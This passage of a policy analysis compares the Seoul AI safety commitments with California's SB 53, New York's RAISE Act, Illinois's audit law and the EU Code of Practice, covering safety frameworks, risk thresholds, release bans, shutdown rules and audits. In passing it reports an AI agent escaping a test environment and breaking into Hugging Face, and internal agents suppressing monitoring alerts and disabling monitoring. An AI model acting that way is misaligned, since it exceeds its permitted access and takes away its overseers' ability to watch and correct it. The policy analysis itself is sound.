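The laws require less than the Seoul commitments only on redaction. A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. At Seoul, the companies said they would share what they withheld from the public with trusted parties. SB 53 only requires a developer to keep the unredacted framework, presumably so that an investigator can ask for it later. It does, however, require large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In Illinois, the outside auditor will see the unredacted framework.

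Coverage is also narrower than it was at Seoul. Mistral and Zhipu promised there to publish a framework, but California's law requires one from either company only if that company meets its compute and revenue thresholds. For the largest developers, the framework promise clearly counts as kept, but the American laws may never apply to some of the companies that missed the Paris deadline.

The European version differs in kind. Under the Code's first commitment, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, implement it and keep it updated, so that the systemic risks from their models are "acceptable". The framework should give a "high-level description" of the processes and measures that a company has in place or plans, according to the Code as quoted in METR's (2025) example framework for developers, which is no more detail than California requires. But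 in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced.

This gives the Commission a standard outside the company's own document. A developer whose framework has fallen behind its competitors' could face action from the Commission and still comply fully with SB 53. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

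### A self-written promise that a court can enforce

No one could enforce the sixth Seoul commitment, which was to adhere to the other commitments. SB 53 replaces it with two rules that the Attorney General can enforce.

The penalty clause in California's law lists four violations: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". The last one covers any promise in the framework, including promises the law doesn't require. If a company writes that two named executives must approve each release, and only one does, it has violated California law, even though the state didn't decide how many executives must approve.

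The second rule bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. A developer has a defense only if it shows that the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is still a violation.

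Under the two rules, a large developer can lawfully skip a step it promised only if it changes its framework first. The report it publishes with each new model must summarise what it did to fulfil the framework. If the report admits that the developer skipped a step, it is evidence of a violation, and falsely claiming that the developer followed the framework is a further violation.

The "comply with" rule gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. A promise of four weeks of outside testing is easier to break, and easier for a prosecutor to prove broken, than a promise of "appropriate" testing. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to take the numbers out, which would worsen the vagueness that Pistillo's critics complained about. This is an inference from the text of the law, not evidence that companies have acted on such advice. Companies do revise their frameworks often.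 METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026, but the number of versions doesn't show whether the policy became stricter or looser.

A company can also be sued under older laws for breaking its safety promises. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its AI agent escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and its conduct a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. SB 53's penalty clause provides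 only for fines, but the law's duties add to those in other laws, so publishing a framework does not protect a company from a suit like Bonta's.

### What happens when a developer weakens its framework

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every model for four weeks before release. A rival is about to launch, and the developer wants to release its own model on 10 March 2027 without the tests.

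If the developer simply does so, it has failed to comply with its framework. So on 1 March it amends the framework to promise outside testing only "where practicable". This is a material modification, so the developer must publish the new framework and a justification by 31 March. The statute sets no standard for a good justification, so "four weeks was too slow" would be enough if it were true, but an invented reason could break the rule on false statements.

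The model can therefore be on sale for three weeks before anyone outside the company reads the new rule. The report published with the model on 10 March would offer a clue, because it has to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A careful reader could compare the report with the old framework, which is still on the company's website, and ask why the biologists were not involved.

The text of SB 53 leaves it unclear which version binds the developer during those three weeks. The law requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the Attorney General could argue that an unpublished framework is not yet binding. The developer would answer that the 30-day allowance makes sense only if changes can take effect before publication.

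After 31 March, nobody in California can use SB 53 to make the developer restore the tests. The new framework still describes an approach to each of the ten subjects, so the Attorney General has no violation to sue over. The Office of Emergency Services cannot reject a framework. An employee who works on these risks may report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, and the law forbids retaliation, but a report would not force the developer to bring the biologists back. The only minimum standard is in the law's definition of a framework, which requires "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A framework with one weakened promise would still meet that definition, though a page that only stated good intentions might not.

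The result would be much the same in New York, although its office could write rules about how much explanation a phrase like "where practicable" needs. An Illinois auditor would check the developer against the new version. In Europe, if the developer had signed the Code, the Commission could ask whether a framework without the tests was still state of the art. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer would have owed the public the same explanation as in California, but with no deadline or fine.

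### Disclosure, safety and "trust but verify"

Critics can fairly say that these requirements regulate what companies tell the public about their safety measures, not the measures themselves. California's legislators came close to saying so when they wrote that they intended SB 53 "to create more transparency" and that collective safety "will depend in part on" developers taking due care. But no section of the law requires due care. A developer can comply whether its own rules are strict or lax, as long as it follows them.

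SB 53 also does less to make companies' frameworks comparable than its findings suggest. The legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the statute only lists subjects to cover, without setting common thresholds or a common format. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, aimed at the right companies, and open to public checking. SB 53 is barely more precise than the Seoul commitments, but it does well on targeting, since it applies to companies that actually train frontier models, and fairly well on public checking.

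The main reply to the critics is that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom's working group produced, summed up its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 on this basis. It argues that rules written too early may entrench the wrong practices, while delay may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, checks what they say, and uses the results to write the next law. The study calls SB 53 a first step and treats how detailed a framework should be as a question California still has to settle, which concedes a good part of the criticism.

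The claim that disclosure produces usable evidence has some support. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure became part of the state's case against OpenAI within about six weeks. This also gives other companies a reason to disclose only what they must, and the ten subjects in SB 53 don't require very much.

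The argument is weaker on verification. Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Under SB 53, the agencies can read incident reports and summaries of internal assessments, hear from whistleblowers, and sue. The statute gives them no right to inspect a developer or test a model. Unlike the Illinois law, it also doesn't require an audit of the framework.

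The argument also depends on someone turning the evidence into new rules. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, but only to three definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. New York's office must include any recommended changes to any part of its statute in its annual reports, starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly gave the state's emergency management agency the same task, starting in 2029.

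## Risk thresholds and the promise not to deploy

A safety framework constrains a company only if it sets a point at which the company must act, and the most drastic action is to keep a model off the market. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Governments separately planned to agree on shared thresholds, but never published any at a summit. California and New York turned the companies' promise to set thresholds into a duty to describe them. Legislators in both states also voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but California's governor vetoed the bill and New York's governor had the ban removed. The promise not to deploy is now a rule only in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

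### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Under the second Seoul commitment, whose full text is in AGORA, companies were to define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and in line with international agreements that those governments had joined. They were also to explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

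The American statutes also cover thresholds but omit these conditions. New York's law, whose wording is close to California's, requires a large developer to describe how it handles "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (New York State Senate). The developer doesn't have to consult anyone about the thresholds, justify where it sets them, or make them clear enough for an outsider to check.

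The statutes also set their threshold at a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, whereas the Seoul threshold marks a risk that is intolerable unless the company reduces it. A company should not deploy a model that stays above the Seoul threshold. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen has crossed the statutory threshold, but whether it has crossed the Seoul threshold depends on how well the company's safeguards stop novices from getting that help. The statutes require the developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy, but they leave the decision to the developer, so the first promise became law in a weaker form.

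The European version is more faithful to the summit commitments. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to describe and justify their criteria for judging a risk acceptable, including a series of risk tiers, and to outline the safeguards each tier would require. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, but they must state their assumptions. They must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to proceed.

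In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare the Code with Chinese and American rules. They note that the tiers should rest on measurable capabilities, and that at least one tier should lie beyond what current models can do. This prevents a company from ending its scale at the level of its latest model, though the company still decides where each tier begins.

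### Thresholds that governments meant to share

The companies' thresholds and the governments' had different purposes. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said at the end of the summit that companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe" (UK government). With a common definition of severe risk, a regulator could have judged whether a company was tolerating too much risk.

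In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the ministers named two dangerous capabilities: helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also listed what an assessment might consider, including a model's propensities, its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and the systems others might build it into. They had not yet decided how much of a capability was too much, but hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

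Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains any of the planned risk thresholds, though officials may have exchanged drafts in private.

Some later rules address some of the same issues. The American definition of catastrophic risk includes both of the ministers' dangers and sets a scale of harm in casualties and damage, but it doesn't specify what result on a biology evaluation should stop a release. The EU's Code singles out four kinds of risk, which Zhang and colleagues list as attacks with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but it lets each company set its own risk tiers. The compute thresholds in all these laws only determine which models the rules cover.

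The closest match to the ministers' plan came from outside government. In July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents, and the framework lists the benchmarks developers should use to test for it. According to Zhang and colleagues, crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The framework is a proposal for developers to adopt, not an agreement among states.

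### SB 1047 and its shutdown rule

Under the fourth Seoul commitment, companies must have processes for continuing to develop or deploy a model only when they judge that the risks left after safeguards are lower than their thresholds. If no safeguard can bring the risks that low, they must give up developing or deploying the model altogether. The company both sets the thresholds and decides whether its model's risks exceed them.

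California's legislature tried to take both decisions away from the company with SB 1047. The bill dates from February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so it did not begin as an attempt to carry out the Seoul promise. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. A developer could not release such a model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little supervision.

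SB 1047 was stricter than the Seoul promise in that a court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the company's own threshold allowed it. It was looser in that its ban did not apply to training, whereas the Seoul companies promised not to *develop* a model whose risks they could not contain. For training, a separate duty in the bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model.

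The bill also contained a shutdown rule, which has no counterpart in the Seoul commitments. Before training began, the developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and switching off the model and all modified versions under its control. The bill left the developer to decide the conditions for a shutdown, but required it to set them out in detail and take into account that a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The rule did not cover copies that other people had already downloaded.

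An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" and expressly did not require certainty. Opponents often argued that it required developers to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which Brookings, the Washington think tank, called a misrepresentation. Legislators later replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks the misrepresentation probably contributed to the change. Rob Sherman of Meta made a better objection, writing to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

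Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave other reasons. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not mention the release ban or the shutdown rule in his message, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

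Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law left out the earlier bill's release ban and shutdown rule, although he had not objected to either. It kept the compute threshold, which he had criticized at length. His wish for evidence fits a law built on disclosure, but the veto message is poor support for the claim that California considered a release ban and rejected it on its merits.

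### How New York lost its release ban

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting alone in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the ban as covering models that the developer itself had judged too risky. The bill contains no such condition, so a company could not have escaped the ban by judging its own model safe.

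Later summaries mostly overlook two other features of the ban. It defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of its model, except for purposes such as developing and evaluating models. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine, so a judge could have ordered a company to withdraw a model before it hurt anyone.

AI companies and start-ups urged Governor Hochul to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). Their lobbyists argued that uniform state laws would give the industry certainty (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). Accounts differ on what Tech:NYC, the local industry association, wanted. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reports that a Tech:NYC representative had publicly asked for something closer to the California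 law. Lapowsky's sources in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said that the association preferred parts of New York's bill and that Hochul went further than it had asked. Both accounts may be true, since the association could have favoured the California model overall and still liked some of New York's wording.

Both opponents and supporters of the bill raised money for Hochul. Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, held fundraisers for her, according to Dayen, and Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, held one that brought in $250,000. A group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in the state. A political action committee funded by the firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. Hochul's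 spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions. The industry got most of what it wanted, but we can't tell from the record whether donations were the reason.

On 9 December 2025 Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the entire bill with California's text, almost word for word. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up her message as take it or leave it. Bores and the Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, would not accept the draft unchanged, and the two sides reached a compromise within ten days. Hochul signed the bill as passed on 19 December and the agreed amendment in March 2026.

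| | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Amended act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous models** | No deployment at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| **Large developers** | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million in annual revenue | As in the draft |
| **Distilled models** | Covered above $5 million in compute | No separate coverage | No separate coverage |
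| **Safety plan** | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk; testing described in detail | How the developer "approaches" the risks | "In detail", how it "handles" them |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

The middle column relies on accounts by Dayen and Lapowsky and on Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), because Hochul's office did not comment on the details. Distilled models are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. The legislature had included them partly to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that the draft "let China off the hook".

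The sponsors recovered a good deal. Besides the 72-hour deadline and the higher fine for repeat violations, they won a duty to report incidents that a developer reasonably believes have occurred, and an office with broader powers than any in California. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores told Route Fifty that it showed SB 53 was "not the ceiling". But nearly everything they recovered concerns what companies must tell the state. They did not win back the ban, or the separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. The power to seek an injunction is also missing from the amended act's penalty clause, and "deploy" now means only making a model available to others. (An audit duty had gone before the bill passed, although the law firm Cooley, in Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), counts it among the amendment's cuts.)

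The amended act broadens the definition of harm, lowering the threshold from 100 casualties to 50 and adding models that evade their developer's control. But it no longer forbids the release of a model that poses these dangers.

Hochul publicly said she wanted "a unified benchmark" with California, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She also complained that the first version lacked specificity. That could well refer to its ban on "unreasonable" risk, but the sentence Davis Wright Tremaine quotes from her memorandum does not mention the ban. Her wish for uniformity explains why her draft had no ban, since California had none, but it explains less well why the ban stayed out, because she accepted differences from California on deadlines, fines and oversight.

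The first version was to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, so the ban may formally have been in force for eight days.

Both states' laws still allow a weaker form of the ban. Lapowsky writes that the California wording would not stop a company from releasing a model that fails its safety tests. That is true unless the company's framework rules out such a release, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The no-deployment promise therefore binds any large developer that includes it in its framework, until the developer removes it.

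### What the Code requires before a model may proceed

Signatories to the EU's Code commit to deciding "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using a model on the basis of whether its systemic risks are acceptable (*AI Act Documents*). At least once before putting a model on the market, a signatory must go through four steps, which Samwald and colleagues set out:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model poses.
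2. Analyse each of them, using evaluations and other evidence.
3. Determine whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its framework.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

Under the Code's Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing or releasing a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first make them acceptable, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access, or withholding or recalling the model. If no safeguard is good enough, it may not release the model. This is the substance of the fourth Seoul commitment, which also covers both development and release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the process also applies before a significant update to an existing model.

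The company still writes and applies the criteria, and it doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. However, it must finalize its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. A company with lax criteria would therefore have to justify them to a regulator that can compare them with its competitors' and order a recall, a check the Seoul promise lacked.

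Signing the Code is voluntary, so the promise counts as kept only for signatories. Other providers must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, but they can propose another way to do it.

### Companies that loosened their own limits

While legislators were debating bans, two of the Seoul signatories made their own limits more conditional. OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed before making any adjustment, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

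Anthropic went further in February 2026 with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, it pledged to pause the training or deployment of a model if the safeguards for that level of capability were not ready. The new version no longer commits Anthropic to pausing regardless of what its competitors do. It separates the steps the company will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular public reports on risk.

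Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be no safer. It also said that evaluations had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped when it wrote the original policy.

It is debatable whether this breaks the Seoul promise. The fourth commitment has no exception for what competitors do, but the preamble lets companies' "approaches" evolve if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did. SB 53, by then in force in California, also lets a developer drop such a pledge if it publishes its reasons.

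### The argument over a legal ban

The vagueness of "unreasonable risk" is a problem. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people, an expected toll of 0.1 deaths, and also speeds up medical research. Neither state's bill specified whether that chance was too high or whether the research counted in the model's favour, so a developer might have learned the answer only in court.

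But courts already judge whether doctors, drivers and manufacturers have acted reasonably, and a regulator could have set out the details for AI. New York's amendment removed the ban, but it also created an office with the power to write rules that could have clarified it.

The more serious objection is that measurement is weak. Brookings concedes that it is hard to uncover everything a frontier model can do, so a reassuring test result may only mean that the testers missed something. A ban could also discourage thorough testing, since a company that finds a danger has produced evidence against itself. New York's bill partly guarded against this by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

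Poor tests undermine a company's own thresholds as much as they undermine a legal standard, as Anthropic found. Waiting for better tests also carries risk. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" (California State Senate).

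Opponents also argued that state rules would help China win the race for AI leadership. A ban in New York would have applied to every large developer whose models were used there, including foreign ones, though it would not have restrained a foreign developer that stayed out of the state. Competition is a much stronger argument against relying on one company's promise, because a company that stops alone bears the whole burden while its rivals carry on. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge is close to the standard argument for a law that binds everyone.

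On balance, the objections are a better argument for a more precise ban, perhaps one that relies on a regulator's rules, than for letting companies set their own limits. Companies' own limits are just as hard to measure, and companies can change them when they become a competitive disadvantage. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, though none is law, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

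## Safety testing by developers and outside auditors

A risk threshold is useful only if tests can reliably show whether a model has crossed it, and the company that wants to release the model usually runs those tests. Outsiders can check the company's work through an outside evaluation, in which they test the model themselves, or an independent audit, in which they examine whether the company followed its safety framework and the law.

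The summit texts, and much of the commentary on the laws, blur the difference between testing a model and auditing whether a company followed its own safety framework. If a framework promises four weeks of testing by outside biologists, the biologists try to get dangerous help out of the model. An auditor checks contracts, dates and test records to see whether the biologists got their four weeks, and might never use the model. A company could pass the audit even if its model alarmed the biologists, as long as its framework allowed the release.

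The EU now legally requires developers to test their models, and the American states do so less directly. Only the EU's Code of Practice calls for outside testing. The summit texts hardly mention audits, but Illinois made them a legal requirement after legislators in California and New York had proposed and dropped them.

### What the summit texts asked for

According to the UK Government's record of the Bletchley session on safety testing, participants agreed that developers have a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing". Governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", before and after deployment. That wording doesn't specify who would carry out these evaluations, so a government could use its own institute, pay a private evaluator, or make developers pay one.

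At the Seoul summit, companies promised to assess their own models but only to consider outside evaluations. On audits, they promised only to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking that they follow their frameworks. Ministers backed "credible external evaluations" without deciding who would carry them out.

| | Developer tests its own model | Outsiders test the model | Outsiders audit the developer |
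|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul commitments** | Firm promise | To be considered "as appropriate" | Explanation only |
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Duty under the Act | Expected under the Code, with two exceptions | No duty under the Act |
| **California and New York** | Duty, through the developer's own framework | Disclosure only | No duty |
| **Illinois** | As in California | Disclosure only | Yearly duty from 2028 |

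### Testing by the developer

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. According to CSIS, providers can use their own staff or outside evaluators.

California's law indirectly requires large developers to test their models, through the rules on frameworks in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A framework must include protocols for assessing catastrophic risk, so a large developer without them would break the law.

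But the developer chooses the tests, how long they last and how hard its staff try to draw out a dangerous ability. A developer that ran one easy biology test, as its framework promised, and reported the result honestly would probably comply. The Seoul commitments left the same choices to companies, so the promise of self-testing counts as kept. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring the framework to cover how the developer reviews its assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, as well as before releasing it.

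Developers' testing of their own models was patchy before these duties applied. According to CSIS, a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. Large developers now have to publish summaries, which should make missing tests easier to spot.

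### Testing by outsiders

Under the Code of Practice, signatories must have outside evaluators test their models. According to CSIS, a company is exempt if its model is similar to an existing one that counts as safe enough, or if it cannot find adequate experts.

The first exception avoids repeating an expensive evaluation for what may be a minor variation on a known model. But it relies on a judgement that the two models are alike, which an outside test might have shown to be wrong. The second exception allows for the shortage of qualified people in a young profession, and companies should find it harder to invoke as the profession grows.

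Even with these exceptions, the clause was among the most disputed in the Code. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Companies objected, with some justification, that the clause went beyond the AI Act, whose text accepts internal evaluation. However, no company has to sign the Code.

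California requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach "using third parties" to assess risks and safeguards, and to state in the report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may lawfully report that none were involved, unless its framework promised otherwise. New York and Illinois copied both provisions.

Whether the commitment to outside testing survived into law depends on which summit text is the baseline. At Seoul, companies promised little more than to consider outside evaluations and explain the role these play, and SB 53 makes that explanation compulsory. At Bletchley, governments accepted a role in making sure such evaluations happen. The American statutes are weaker than that, because they only ensure that the public learns whether an evaluation happened. Government institutes test some models, but under voluntary agreements.

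A bill pending in Michigan might go further. CSIS lists the bill with the Illinois law as making "third-party evaluations" mandatory, but it uses that term for both audits and model tests, so its summary doesn't show which Michigan would require. Law firms also conflate the two. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, for example, describes the Illinois duty as "safety audits of frontier AI models", although the auditors will examine developers rather than models.

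### How California and New York dropped audits

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed obligations on auditors as well as developers. The report he commissioned after the veto, published in June 2025, favoured outside evaluation of models. A month later, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to retain an outside auditor, but they removed the requirement before the bill passed in September.

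CSIS calls the third party in that clause an evaluator. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says advocates in California failed to win an auditing requirement, a description that fits the clause better if the clause resembled the later one in Illinois. CSIS attributes the clause's removal to industry opposition and a lack of agreement among those involved, but doesn't identify who insisted on it.

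New York's legislators dropped the RAISE Act's audit requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025. Cooley describes the requirement as an annual compliance audit and a published, redacted report, and according to CSIS it met fierce opposition. Cooley and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) both mistakenly date its removal to the negotiations after the bill passed. Governor Hochul's rewrite is therefore not the reason New York has no audits, but it made their return less likely by bringing the law closer to California's.

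### What the Illinois law requires

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of two main drafts of Illinois's SB 315 on 11 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, 2026) and the second, a rewrite, on 19 May. The audit clause that became law comes from the second draft, also published by the Illinois General Assembly.

| | Draft of 11 May | Final text |
|---|---|---|
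| **Start** | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| **Who may audit** | A third party; no further conditions | A third party with demonstrated competence and no financial ties to the developer |
| **What the auditor sees** | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | All materials "reasonably necessary", under security rules that the developer may set |
| **What the auditor reports** | Any instances of noncompliance found | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
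| **What the public sees** | A redacted report, with no deadline | A redacted report and a summary, within 30 days of the developer receiving the report |
| **What the state sees on request** | The report, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and other listed reasons |

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the fee depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The enrolled Illinois bill doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether, for example, a large consulting contract with the developer would disqualify an auditor.

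An auditor must have shown that it can do the work, including through experience of "employing or contracting with" technical experts in frontier model safety, but it does not need a licence. An accounting firm that has hired such experts or a research group that already tests models could therefore qualify.

Auditors are entitled to the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. To protect its secrets, the developer can make them read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Their report must then cover:

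- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor has to sign the audit report. The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting falls under a different section, so an auditor would review it only to the extent that the developer's framework covers incidents.

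The first draft would have let state officials read almost the whole audit report, but the final text lets a developer withhold from the Attorney General much of what it withholds from the public. The law exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, although no clause entitles the state to obtain one. Presumably the Attorney General could still demand a full copy in a lawsuit.

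An unfavorable audit report carries no automatic penalty, but it would give the Attorney General evidence for a suit against a developer for violating its framework, even if redactions hid some details. The statute sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first published reports may come well after January 2028.

Like California, Illinois lets developers follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's own. The rewrite of 19 May also strengthened the audit duty by allowing this only if the federal rule requires independent audits that are roughly as strict or stricter. A federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify, although Congress could still override the state law.

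### Why Illinois kept its audits

The best-documented difference is that two of the largest developers supported the bill. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that SB 315 came out of private talks that included Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had hired lobbyists in the state capital. OpenAI's vice president for global policy endorsed the bill on 13 May, and a lobbyist for Anthropic told a Senate committee that the company also supported it.

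On 13 May the published text was still the first draft, which would have started audits in 2027 and set few limits on what the state could read. Both companies were therefore willing to back the stricter version in public. They may have known that changes were coming, so this doesn't prove they would have supported it unchanged.

OpenAI said it wanted national standards and that, without federal action, similar state laws were creating "a de facto nationwide approach". MultiState reports that the company calls this "reverse federalism". *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly describes the three state laws as essentially a national framework. The desire for uniform rules explains why a company would want Illinois to copy California, but not why it would accept an audit that California doesn't require.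 Companies already working with outside evaluators may have expected the audit to cost them less than it would cost their rivals, though neither company gave this reason.

The audit requirement may also have been easier to accept than child protection rules for chatbots. An Illinois House bill by Representative Daniel Didech, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined the two. Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version before switching to SB 315, citing "recommendations and red lines" from the talks. Anthropic had also supported the broader bill. SB 315 includes the audits but not the child protection rules, so whoever drew the red lines seems to have objected more to those rules.

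One legislator, Edly-Allen, gave this reason: "We need to have outside reporting rather than reporting from within." Didech took over as SB 315's chief sponsor in the House, and LegiScan lists 11 Republicans among the bill's many sponsors. Because California and New York already had laws in place, Illinois legislators could concentrate on what to add to them.

Company support was probably the most important of these factors. It split the industry, with trade associations opposing a measure that two leading developers had publicly accepted. But Illinois is a single case, and the sources on California and New York contain too little detail about the negotiations to show that the same support would have kept the audit requirements in those states' bills.

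### The objection that there are no auditors

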